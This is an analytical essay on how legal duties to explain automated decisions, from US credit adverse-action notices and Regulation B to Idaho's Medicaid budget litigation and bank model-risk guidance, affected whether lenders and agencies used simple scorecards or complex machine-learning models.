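# How explanation requirements in credit and public services shaped which models were built

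## What explanation mandates are and how they could change a model

An explanation mandate is a legal or official duty to say why an automated decision came out as it did, or how the system that made it works. Such duties are older than most of the technology they now apply to. Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons to applicants they reject. Public agencies have had to justify cuts in benefits, sometimes before a judge, and some governments now publish lists of the algorithms they use. This history is also relevant to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Regulators may want their developers to give up some capability in return for systems that people can inspect, and officials have long asked for something similar in credit and public services.

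Suppose a bank refuses a car loan because the applicant's credit score falls just short of its cutoff. The bank must give its decision within 30 days of receiving the completed application, and the applicant may demand the principal reasons for the refusal. Those reasons must accurately describe the factors the bank scored, but they don't have to explain how or why the factors counted against the applicant. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notice rule, a bank may just write "length of residence."

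K.C., a woman in Idaho with a developmental disability, could demand a fuller explanation. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the care that let her live outside an institution, up to a yearly limit that the state calculated with software. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), in K.W. v. Armstrong, shows how her limit for 2011 to 2012 was calculated. The software started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments for the rest of an assessment form. The state had changed the constant, the variables and their weights in July 2011, according to Midpage's summary of an earlier appeal ruling, and many budgets fell. Courthouse News reported that the benchmark budget fell by more than half, from $54,965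 to $24,476.

The state's letters gave the new, lower amount but didn't explain the reduction. Federal rules entitled recipients to the specific reasons, the regulation behind them and an explanation of their right to a hearing (eCFR, *Content of notice*). The state called the reasons trade secrets and withheld the formula, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil-liberties group that represented the plaintiffs.

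### Three kinds of mandate

The bank and the state each had to give an individual reasons, which requires explaining one decision, whereas a duty to disclose to the public covers the whole system. Idaho accepted a duty of public disclosure in a partial settlement that gave the public a right to inspect and copy the models and tools behind the budgets. Governments that keep an algorithm register, a public list describing the algorithms they use, accept a milder form of that duty without a lawsuit.

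Reasons given to a court must go deeper, because a judge can ask whether anyone should rely on the tool. Judge B. Lynn Winmill examined how the Idaho department had built its software. The department had started with 3,512 participant records, discarded the erroneous and incomplete ones, and kept 733. Its own staff estimated that up to 10 or 15 per cent of participants would get too small a budget. Winmill held that a tool this unreliable took benefits away arbitrarily and so violated due process. K.C. would not have learned any of this from even a clear statement of her additions and subtractions.

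Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, draw a further distinction that applies across these kinds: outcome-based explanations list the facts that mattered to a decision, while logic-based ones describe the rules. US credit law requires outcome-based explanations, so a lender can comply without disclosing its model. The European Union's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they interpret as a description of how the model works.

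Selbst and Barocas also distinguish secret models from inscrutable ones. Idaho's software was secret, but anyone who could add and subtract could have followed it once the state handed over the figures. Disclosure was therefore enough, and the type of model could stay the same. People can't understand an inscrutable model even when they can read every line of it. A demand for explanation gives the builder a reason to choose a different type of model only when the model is inscrutable.

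### From the scorecard to the neural network

The oldest of the models in question is the scorecard, which gives points for each characteristic of an applicant and adds them up. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how builders make one. They gather records of past borrowers, some of whom repaid and some of whom did not, and cut each characteristic into ranges: the share of a credit limit in use might become "above 90 percent", "between 50 percent and 90 percent" and "below 50 percent". Then they estimate how much each range should count, usually by logistic regression. If p is the probability that a borrower repays, the regression has the form

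log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x records a characteristic and each b is a weight learned from the data. Rescaling the weights gives the points. A typical model had eight to fifteen characteristics. Because the terms only add, moving an applicant from one range to another changes the total by the same number of points whatever else is in the file, and a clerk can see where an applicant lost points by reading down the card.

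Gradient-boosted trees lack that property. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in a number. Training fits one small tree, then fits each new tree to the remaining errors, often for hundreds of rounds, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees. Because a tree may test one input only after a certain answer about another, the effect of each input comes to depend on the others. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), by the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab, gives the example that late mortgage payments might be highly predictive of default when the applicant owes more than $200,000, in which case neither fact alone accounts for the score.

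A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, applying a non-linear function to each sum before passing it to the next layer. The quantities in the middle layers may not correspond to anything on an application form. FinRegLab lists boosted trees and neural networks among the most common machine-learning approaches in credit, and these models typically use hundreds of inputs, sometimes thousands. They are attractive for their accuracy, since they pick up patterns that a sum of separate effects misses.

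### Inspectable models and explanations after the fact

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin with the distinction that organises this field, between models whose structure a person can read and black-box models. The readable kind, here called inspectable models, includes scorecards, short decision trees and regressions with few terms. Black-box models are too complex to follow from input to output, and a separate method computes an explanation afterwards, known as a post hoc explanation. The book illustrates the value of reading a model with an additive model of deaths from pneumonia, which contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The data showed this pattern because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively, with good results. Doctors could see the rule and recognise the danger of sending asthmatic patients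 home because of it.

Post hoc methods take several forms. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes surrogates, which are simpler models fitted around the complex one, and counterfactuals, which give the change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. In its credit example, the applicant would have got the loan at 50 or younger, which is informative but doesn't help someone who is 60. Another common method, Shapley values, divides a score difference among the factors by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be changed.

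All of these raise the question of faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The problem hardly arises with an inspectable model, because the model itself is the explanation.

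The border between the two is less sharp than the terms suggest, because how inspectable a model is varies by degree and depends on what one wants to know. Selbst and Barocas repeat a case that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980, a scoring system in which applicants with less than six months at their address got 39 points, those with six months to a year and five months got 30, and those with a year and a half to three years and five months got 27. An applicant had to stay seven and a half years to reach 39 again. Although every number is visible, it is hard to know what a refused applicant should make of them. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) adds that some kinds of explanation take a prohibitive amount of calculation even for decision trees, rule lists and their ensembles.

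### How a mandate could reach the model

The most direct way a mandate can change which models are built is by ruling out a type of model. A law might do so openly, or by demanding an explanation that a complex model cannot have. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for the second case. If a model's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, any shorter account of the model must be wrong somewhere. A regulator who requires an account that is both free of error and short enough for a person to understand therefore in effect bans every model above a certain complexity.

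Few explanation duties require that much. A credit notice covers one refusal and names a handful of factors. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that such explanations put no limit on a model's complexity and don't require the lender to disclose the model. This seriously weakens the claim that the terms of the American notice rule forced lenders to build simple models. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) estimates what a stricter rule would cost a single firm by comparing its profits with and without a restriction to customer-targeting policies that an employee could state in one sentence.

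A mandate can also make one type of model easier to defend while leaving every type lawful. A bank that uses logistic regression can show an examiner its inputs and weights, and FinRegLab notes that decades of use have made certain statistical measures of each input's importance widely accepted. A bank with a boosted-tree model must first persuade the examiner that its method of measuring importance is sound. If the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the extra documentation, staff time and legal risk, the bank stays with regression.

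The pressure to build simpler models eases once vendors sell a cheaper way to comply. FinRegLab describes SHAP, a family of techniques for estimating Shapley values, as particularly important in enabling lenders to use machine-learning models at all, and many vendors have built such techniques into their platforms. Here the duty to explain creates demand for explanation software, and lenders use the black-box model. Counting only the mandates in force, and treating each as a push towards simplicity, would get the direction of the effect wrong.

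Finally, the deployer may abandon the system. Idaho came near this in 2023, while introducing a new assessment and budget model. Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, reports that a magistrate judge told the state either to let people appealing a budget cut see the assessment's user manual or to find another vendor. According to the 2023 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, the state had argued that "unfettered dissemination" might lead the manual's owner to end its contract with the company running the assessments. An agency can lose even a simple tool this way if a supplier would rather withdraw than disclose.

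### The causal problem

For decades, lenders subject to explanation mandates mostly used simple models, but the timing makes it doubtful that the mandates were the reason. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon 2007), a history of the scoring firm Fair, Isaac, records that the firm had installed the first commercial scorecards by 1958, for a finance company called American Investment. Congress did not pass the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the source of the notice duty, until 1974.

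Poon's interviews point to other causes. Retail clerks in small towns had to work out the score by hand without calculators, and adding was easier for them than multiplying. Data were also scarce and expensive. Analysts photographed handwritten ledger cards in suburban loan offices, and women working at home for a few cents a file turned the images into codes for punch cards. The firm took only five variables from credit bureau reports because each additional one meant more coding. The bureaus' own records were thin because limited computer memory led them to drop more nuanced information about borrowers, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*. Habit was another cause. One analyst told Poon it was ironic that the most sophisticated credit decisions still used a form devised for a small finance company.

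Lenders may also have had little to gain from complexity. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that where outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are usually simple. If that holds for credit, lenders who chose a simple model gave up nothing, and the mandate does not explain their choice. The Federal Reserve says models stayed small partly because characteristics in a credit file overlap so heavily that the later ones add little, which fits this reading. But it also mentions a wish to keep complexity "manageable", which could mean limiting computing costs, staff time or the trouble of explaining refusals.

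Three sorts of evidence could help to separate these causes. One is a comparison of models built before and after a mandate, to see whether builders changed course. Early American scorecards were already additive before the notice rule, so the rule did not create that form. Whether it later kept the form in place is harder to tell, because scoring spread through the largest lenders between the late 1950s and the end of the 1970s, on both sides of the 1974 Act. A cleaner test would need a moment when the legal demand changed but data and computing power did not.

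Comparing covered with uncovered firms avoids the problem of timing. In US lending, this works better for studying the effects of supervision than those of notices. Guidance on model risk management, the procedures by which banks build, check and monitor their models, does not apply to every lender, so researchers can test whether non-bank lenders under lighter supervision adopted complex models sooner. FinRegLab found adoption concentrated among large banks and non-bank financial technology firms, which complicates the idea that supervision simply held banks back. The notice duty, however, applies to both banks and non-banks. It is looser for credit to larger businesses, but the biggest of those loans make a poor control group because they are few and distinctive enough that lenders judge them case by case.

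Builders' stated reasons are the most direct evidence of why they chose a model, but they also need the most care. Poon's source for the story of the clerks who could not multiply joined the company in the early 1980s and was repeating what colleagues had told him. A design document from the time would be better evidence. So would a lender's letter to its regulator, although a firm lobbying against a rule has a strong motive to blame the rule for a model it might have chosen anyway.

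## How the US credit-notice rule fits the points scorecard

Refused credit applicants gained the right to reasons in stages between 1970 and 1977. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status but did not include that right, so 1974 is slightly too early as the dividing line for comparing credit models before and after the notice duty.

### From naming the credit bureau to giving reasons

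Congress took the first step in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates the firms that compile people's credit histories. The act required a lender that rejected an applicant because of a credit report to name the bureau that supplied it, but not the item in the report that led to the rejection. Representative Leonor Sullivan complained in 1975 that many consumers who were refused credit went to the bureau and found nothing adverse in their records. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the White House file on the bill that resolved the issue, includes her remarks.

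Sullivan tried in committee to write a right to reasons into the law but lost on an 18 to 18 tie. The Federal Reserve Board moved faster through Regulation B, its detailed rules under the 1974 Act. The first version, issued in October 1975, already required lenders to give reasons. The Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1977) records that the Board soon afterwards exempted business loans above $100,000 from this requirement.

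Sullivan had worried that someone might challenge the Board's authority to demand reasons. Congress removed that doubt in March 1976 with the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, which rewrote the Act's central section under the heading "Prohibited discrimination; reasons for adverse action". The new section took effect on March 23, 1977.

Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* opens with the Senate committee's reasons for requiring lenders to explain refusals. The committee expected that lenders who knew they had to explain a refusal would be less likely to discriminate. It also expected applicants to learn something useful, such as that they were refused because they had lived in the area only a short time, had recently changed jobs or were already over-extended. Each of these reasons is a single fact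 about the applicant, and a scorecard also treats an applicant as a list of single facts.

Critics in Congress objected to the cost of sending written notices. The general counsel of the government's Office of Consumer Affairs replied that the 1970 Act already required almost every lender to write to applicants it refused, so adding the reasons would cost a "negligible" amount. Neither side raised the possibility that a lender might have to give up a more accurate model.

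### When a lender owes a notice, and what goes in it

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, an adverse action includes refusing credit, revoking it, changing the terms of an existing arrangement and refusing to lend substantially what the applicant asked for. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B from the Board in 2011, defines the term in more detail. If a bank offers a smaller loan than the applicant wanted and the applicant takes it, the bank has not taken an adverse action. Worsening the terms for a whole class of accounts is not an adverse action either, though worsening them for one customer is. The CFPB also excludes steps a lender takes because the customer is in default, and most refusals of a card at the till.

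The 30-day limit runs from the completed application, or from the action itself if it concerns an existing account. The lender can put the reasons in the letter or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, in which case the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to answer. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give the notice and the reasons orally.

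CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* bars lenders from citing their internal standards or policies as the reason for an adverse decision, and from telling applicants merely that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The second prohibition affects the model itself, because a lender that scores its applicants must find its reasons in the factors that make up the score. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and four has become the usual maximum.

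The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score in its decision to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries (requests for the person's credit report) is one of them. The key factors behind a score can differ from the principal reasons for a refusal. For example, a car lender might combine a bureau's score with the applicant's income and the age of the car, and then refuse because of the car. Copying the key factors into the letter therefore does not satisfy the duty to give reasons, although the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) discusses some model notices that combine the content both statutes require.

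### What the rule asks of a model

When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If an applicant lost the decisive points because of the age of their car, the lender must list "age of automobile" in the letter, even though the applicant may not see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

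Under a parallel rule, loan officers who decide by judgment must give reasons that relate to the factors they actually reviewed. Many lenders combine scoring with judgment. If an applicant fails the score, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the officer looked at facts that were also scored. If the score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

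A points scorecard meets the conditions for scoring systems almost automatically. Every row of the card is a factor that the lender scores, so a clerk who reads down the rows cannot cite a factor that played no part. The rows also add up to the total. Suppose a refused applicant has a₁, a₂, … aₖ points on the card's k factors, and the lender compares this person with a reference applicant, real or constructed, who has r₁, r₂, … rₖ. Then

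total gap = (r₁ − a₁) + (r₂ − a₂) + … + (rₖ − aₖ)

and the shortfalls on the separate factors account for the whole gap, with nothing left over in which a principal reason could hide. The lender sorts the shortfalls from largest to smallest and names the factors at the top. Since it need not explain how or why they counted, the names are enough.

Gradient-boosted trees don't produce such a list. A model might deduct 30 points only when an applicant has both a recent late payment and a nearly full credit card. Removing either factor would restore all 30 points, so attributing 30 to each would double the actual deduction. The lender could attribute 15 to each, but it would have to choose and defend that convention, because the split doesn't appear anywhere in the model.

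### Two reference applicants, two sets of reasons

A lender using a scorecard still has one choice to make, which is whom to compare the applicant with. The CFPB commentary describes two methods. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

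In the following invented example the pass mark is 165. Utilisation means the share of available credit that the applicant is using.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 20 | 75 | 35 |
| Utilisation | 30 | 45 | 15 | 48 | 18 |
| Length of history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
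| Inquiries | 25 | 35 | 10 | 37 | 12 |
| Total | 115 | 170 | 55 | 210 | 95 |

Payment history is the first reason under both methods of comparison. The second is utilisation if the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, and length of history if it compares the applicant with everyone. In this example, people who barely pass also tend to have short credit histories, so a short history does little to distinguish the refused applicant from them. The commentary permits both methods and any other that produces results substantially similar to either one's.

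The choice of reference applicant affects what the person who receives the letter does next. Someone who reads "utilisation" can pay down a card this month, but someone who reads "length of history" can do little but wait. This example has only four factors, so a letter with four reasons would list them all, and the choice would change only their order. Most scorecards have more factors, so the choice can determine whether a factor appears in the letter at all.

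Improving on the stated reasons also does not guarantee approval. This applicant is 50 points short of the pass mark. Raising payment history and utilisation to the averages of applicants who barely passed would add 35 points, for a total of 150, and the bank would refuse again. Raising the two leading factors under the other method to the averages of all applicants would add 65 points, for a total of 180, well above the pass mark. The letter does not have to mention points, so the applicant could not tell these situations apart.

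Even a fully inspectable model does not yield a unique set of principal reasons. The scorecard fixes the points, but which shortfalls are largest depends on the comparison the lender chooses. A black-box model adds a further difficulty, because the lender must first decide how to divide the score among factors. Some disagreement between explanations would occur even with a four-line scorecard, so it would be unfair to blame all of it on the black-box model.

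### Reason codes and standard forms

In practice, lenders assemble these letters from standard phrases. The builder of a scorecard gives each factor a reason code, which is a phrase such as "too many recent inquiries". When the system refuses an applicant, it computes the shortfall on each factor, sorts the shortfalls and prints the phrases for the largest. Because each factor has its own phrase, the lender can write and check the whole list before scoring anyone.

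The regulation also includes sample notices. The 2008 edition of the Federal Reserve Board's *Appendix C to Part 202—Sample Notification Forms* contained ten forms, four of them for telling applicants about adverse action. The forms list reasons that lenders commonly give, but Consumer Compliance Outlook notes that a lender whose actual reasons are missing from the form should add or substitute its own. A lender that ticks the closest listed reason instead of giving the true one has broken the rule.

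A stated reason can be accurate but uninformative. In the scoring system that Winnie Taylor described, an applicant who had lived in the same place for two years got fewer points than a newcomer. "Length of residence" would be a correct reason for refusing that applicant, but most readers would take it to mean that two years was too short.

### The regulation's test of a sound scoring system

Regulation B also sets a quality standard for scoring systems. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. Its builder must have designed it to judge creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, and used accepted statistical methods to develop and validate it. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it when its predictions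 weaken.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* suggests how a lender might monitor whether its scoring system still predicts well, such as by calculating the delinquency rate in each score band or checking whether recent applicants still resemble those used to validate the system. A lender may buy a system from another firm or build one from several lenders' pooled data, as long as it validates the system on its own customers once it has enough of them. That provision suited firms like Fair, Isaac, which sold scorecards to lenders.

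None of these criteria mentions addition, points or the number of factors, so a neural network could pass if its builder tested it properly. A system that fails is still legal, since the test determines only whether a lender may use age as a predictive factor. The regulation classes a system that fails as judgmental, and the lender may consider age only to assess a pertinent element of creditworthiness, such as how long an applicant's income is likely to last.

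Age is in the test because of a compromise Congress reached in 1976. The Senate wanted to let scientifically sound scoring systems consider both age and receipt of public assistance. The House bill had no such provision, and the negotiators agreed to allow only age, provided that no system assigned a negative value to being elderly. The Board set the threshold for "elderly" at 62, the earliest age for Social Security retirement benefits. It then forbade lenders to give applicants aged 62 or older fewer points for age than the best-scoring younger group.

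On age, the law did dictate part of a model's form. A lender using a scorecard complies by changing the points in one row. The rule is harder even to state for a model in which the effect of age depends on everything else in the file, because such a model has no separate score for age. The restriction probably reduced accuracy only slightly. The House committee's 1975 report included figures from the retailer Montgomery Ward, whose customers aged 65 and over had 1.63 per cent of their balances two to eight months overdue, compared with 7.95 per cent for those aged 18 to 24. One retailer's raw figures can't establish how much accuracy a full model would have lost, but they suggest that lenders had little statistical reason to penalise elderly applicants.

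The commentary gives lenders a reason to adopt some kind of scoring, because it describes scoring systems as generally treating all applicants objectively and so avoiding the unequal treatment that individual discretion can bring. An earlier version added that neutral factors in a score could still be challenged under the "effects test", which is whether a factor disproportionately harms a protected group. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule of April 22, 2026 removed that test from the regulation. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Lenders thus lost one reason under this Act to examine what each factor in a model does, but the CFPB's list of changes does not include the notice rule.

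### Whether the rule created the scorecard or preserved it

The scorecard predates the rule. Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded their firm in 1956 and had scorecards in commercial use within two years. By the time Congress debated reasons for refusal, scoring was familiar enough that the Senate committee gave it a chapter in its report and Congress wrote "any empirically derived credit system" into the statute. In April 1976 the Board asked witnesses at a hearing what should count as a statistically sound system.

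This history largely explains why the fit is so close. Both comparison methods in the commentary start with the applicant's score on each factor, which scorecards provide and few other models do. The restriction on points for age also assumes that each factor has its own score. The rule was based on the scorecard, so their resemblance is poor evidence that the rule shaped the models.

The rule could still have helped to keep scorecards in place, because additive models give lenders more legal certainty. Since 1976 the Act has protected lenders from liability for anything they do in good faith to conform with an official interpretation. A lender that applies either comparison method to a scorecard is doing exactly what the official commentary describes. A lender with a more complex model must argue that its own method gives substantially similar results, but the model has no factor scores,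 so the official methods cannot be run on it for comparison.

It is harder to judge how much that certainty was worth. The 1976 amendments capped punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual and, for a class action, at the lesser of $500,000 or one per cent of the lender's net worth. Sullivan had dismissed the earlier class-action ceiling of $100,000 as inconsequential to a very large national lender. A big bank that expected a complex model to save it millions in bad debts is unlikely to have given up the model over damages of that size, though it might have feared its supervisors more.

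Knight (2020), in *AI and Machine Learning-Based Credit Underwriting and Adverse Action Under the ECOA*, argues that the pressure is much stronger. Knight, then a law student, considers disclosure simple under traditional models but calls machine-learning underwriting "fundamentally irreconcilable" with the notice requirements, mainly because he thinks an average consumer would not understand the true reasons. He warns that lenders may have to forgo it. His argument is a serious objection to the policy, since Congress wanted applicants to learn from their letters, but it is weaker as a reading of the law, because the commentary requires lenders to name the actual factor even if the applicant cannot see its relevance. His warning is also a prediction about what lenders will do, and confirming it would take evidence of their actual choices.

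The timing also limits the claim. A rule can preserve a type of model only when lenders have a practical alternative, and in the early years of the notice duty the usual alternative to a scorecard was a loan officer's judgment, which the regulation also allowed. Meanwhile the scorecard spread further. Fair, Isaac introduced its general-purpose FICO score, calculated from credit bureau files, in 1989, and in 1995 the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended that lenders use it. By the time machine-learning models became a realistic choice, lenders already had decades of codes, forms and software built around points for separate factors. Replacing these would have been expensive even without a notice rule, so a lender's decision to keep its scorecard is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

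## How bank and consumer regulators treated complex credit models, 2011 to 2026

Large banks had more reason to worry about their supervisors than about lawsuits over refusal letters, because examiners review a bank's model files whether or not a customer has complained. From 2011 to 2026, examiners used the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it.

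### How a bank's model reached approval

Under SR 11-7, bank analysts who wanted to replace a car-loan scorecard with gradient-boosted trees would start with a written statement of the model's purpose. They would document its design and logic, explain the mathematics and its approximations, show that the data suited the task, and compare the approach with alternatives. They would also test the model, including on extreme inputs and under unusual market conditions.

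The file then went to validators, who generally had no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's copy of the same guidance, adopted for the banks it supervises, divides their work into three parts. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what borrowers later did, and ongoing monitoring checks that the model keeps working after launch. The third part, conceptual soundness, required validators to judge whether the builders' design choices were well informed and "consistent with published research and with sound industry practice".

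If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to bar or tightly restrict the model's use until the deficiencies were resolved. If they were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was supposed to reject the model. A model that passed went into a firm-wide inventory, and the bank reviewed it at least once a year.

Banks decided whether to approve a model, and examiners judged how they made that decision. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners, directed them to review the documentation, the problems validators had raised and management's response. About 50 of its pages were examination procedures and questionnaires. Analysts who built boosted-tree models therefore mostly heard about examiners' doubts from colleagues in validation, who had to be ready to defend any model they passed.

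### Why complexity cost more

SR 11-7 made complex models more expensive to use, though it did not prohibit any type of model. The regulators told banks that model risk increases with complexity and that complex models need more rigorous validation. They also wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, and a scorecard itself provides much of that documentation.

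Part of the extra work came from interactions between inputs. The regulators recommended changing several inputs at once to look for unexpected effects. An additive scorecard has no interactions, so a card with 12 characteristics needs only 12 checks. If any two of a model's k inputs can interact, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to check, or 66 pairs for 12 inputs and 124,750 for 500. Interactions among three or more inputs would add further checks. A computer can run the tests, but a person has to decide whether a strange pattern reflects real borrowers or a fault in the model, and write down why.

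The appeal to industry practice also favoured older methods, because the first bank to propose boosted trees could point to little industry use of them, even if it could cite plenty of published research.

The regulators also warned banks that conservatism was no excuse for failing to improve a model, and encouraged them to benchmark each model against others. A bank that benchmarked its scorecard against boosted trees might learn how much accuracy it was giving up. The regulators let banks buy models whose code the vendor kept secret, as long as the vendor supplied evidence of how it had developed and tested the model. The bank then relied more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. SR 11-7 thus required banks to explain their models to their own reviewers and to examiners, but it accepted test results as a partial substitute for inspecting the model itself.

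Much of this expense is fixed, because validating a model takes about the same work whether it scores ten thousand loans or ten million. That may be why FinRegLab found machine-learning models concentrated among large banks, which faced demanding supervision but could spread the cost over many loans. If so, SR 11-7 discouraged complex models most at banks with few loans, which had the least to gain from better accuracy.

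### Lenders outside the guidance

The 2011 guidance covered national banks, bank holding companies, state banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and other institutions whose primary supervisor was the OCC or the Federal Reserve. It did not apply to other state banks until the FDIC adopted it in June 2017. The FDIC generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

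Throughout the period, the guidance did not apply to independent finance companies and online lenders with no bank supervisor. It could still affect them indirectly, because a bank that bought a model from such a firm had to validate its own use of it. An online lender that wanted to sell its model to banks therefore had a commercial reason to build one that their validators could accept. This makes any comparison between covered and uncovered lenders less clear-cut, since some uncovered lenders were designing models for covered banks.

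### The consumer regulator's position, 2020 to 2023

The notice duty did bind independent lenders, and the CFPB was its main federal interpreter. In 2020 the CFPB took an encouraging line on complex models. In its web post *Innovation spotlight*, it acknowledged that uncertainty about the rules "may be slowing" the adoption of AI, especially in credit decisions. This suggests that explanation rules might have been holding back complex models, though the CFPB gave no measurement of the effect.

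In the post, the CFPB said the rules had "built-in flexibility", which let a lender name a factor without explaining it and give reasons that are not on any official form. The CFPB also invited lenders to test new kinds of notice under programmes that offered some legal protection. It admitted that its two example methods for finding principal reasons dated from 1982 and might be hard to apply to AI models. It said it wanted to explore the accuracy of explanation methods for complex models.

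In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that the law does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for its credit decisions. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own methods.

The circular's first endnote was the part most relevant to choosing a model. The CFPB wrote that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". A lender that took this seriously could either find a way to prove that its explanations were faithful or choose a model that needed no approximation. The CFPB did not specify what proof would be enough, so a cautious compliance department had good reason to prefer an inspectable model.

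The CFPB also added a banner to the 2020 post calling it an "incomplete description" of the requirements. The regulation had not changed in the meantime. Both documents required accurate reasons, but in the earlier one the CFPB assumed that the tools for producing them would become available.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the wording of the reasons. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of their profession, the CFPB thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had accused the card company CompuCredit of a similar practice, reducing credit lines partly because customers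 used pawn shops and night clubs.

This second circular gave lenders more reason to limit their data than to change the form of their models. A lender could use a neural network and still comply if it could name the input that mattered. But a lender with thousands of behavioural inputs would need thousands of precise phrases to describe them, including some it would be embarrassed to disclose. Dropping those inputs would be easier and would also make the model smaller.

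Lenders kept using advanced models. In January 2025, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reported findings from examinations of firms that used credit scoring models, including card and car lenders. Its opening sentence, quoted in Financial Services Perspectives' *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (2025), said that there is "no 'advanced technology' exception" to consumer finance law. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) described the findings as the CFPB's clearest directions yet on how to derive reasons from machine-learning models. Examiners were by then arguing with lenders about explanation methods, so the circulars had evidently not driven those lenders back to scorecards.

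### The withdrawal of both circulars

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day under new leadership.

The CFPB explained why it was withdrawing guidance in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. It was also cutting its enforcement to what statute requires, partly because other federal agencies and the states do much of the same work. It argued that nobody was entitled to rely on guidance that had never been binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" while its review continued.

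The CFPB complained that its guidance had in many instances been inconsistent with the statutes it interpreted. One example was a 2023 advisory opinion that read limits on fees into a statute that did not mention them, but the CFPB did not single out either circular. The complaint is only partly fair to the two circulars, because most of what they required came straight from Regulation B and its official commentary, both of which remain in force. Withdrawing the circulars removed the CFPB's own additions, including the examples about professions and shopping and, most importantly, the warning that lenders must validate post hoc explanations.

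A court could still reach the same view of post hoc explanations from the word "accurately" in the commentary. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumers' lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation. But lenders can no longer assume that the main federal consumer agency will argue for that view.

### The April 2026 changes

The bank supervisors loosened their own guidance a year later. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

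| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
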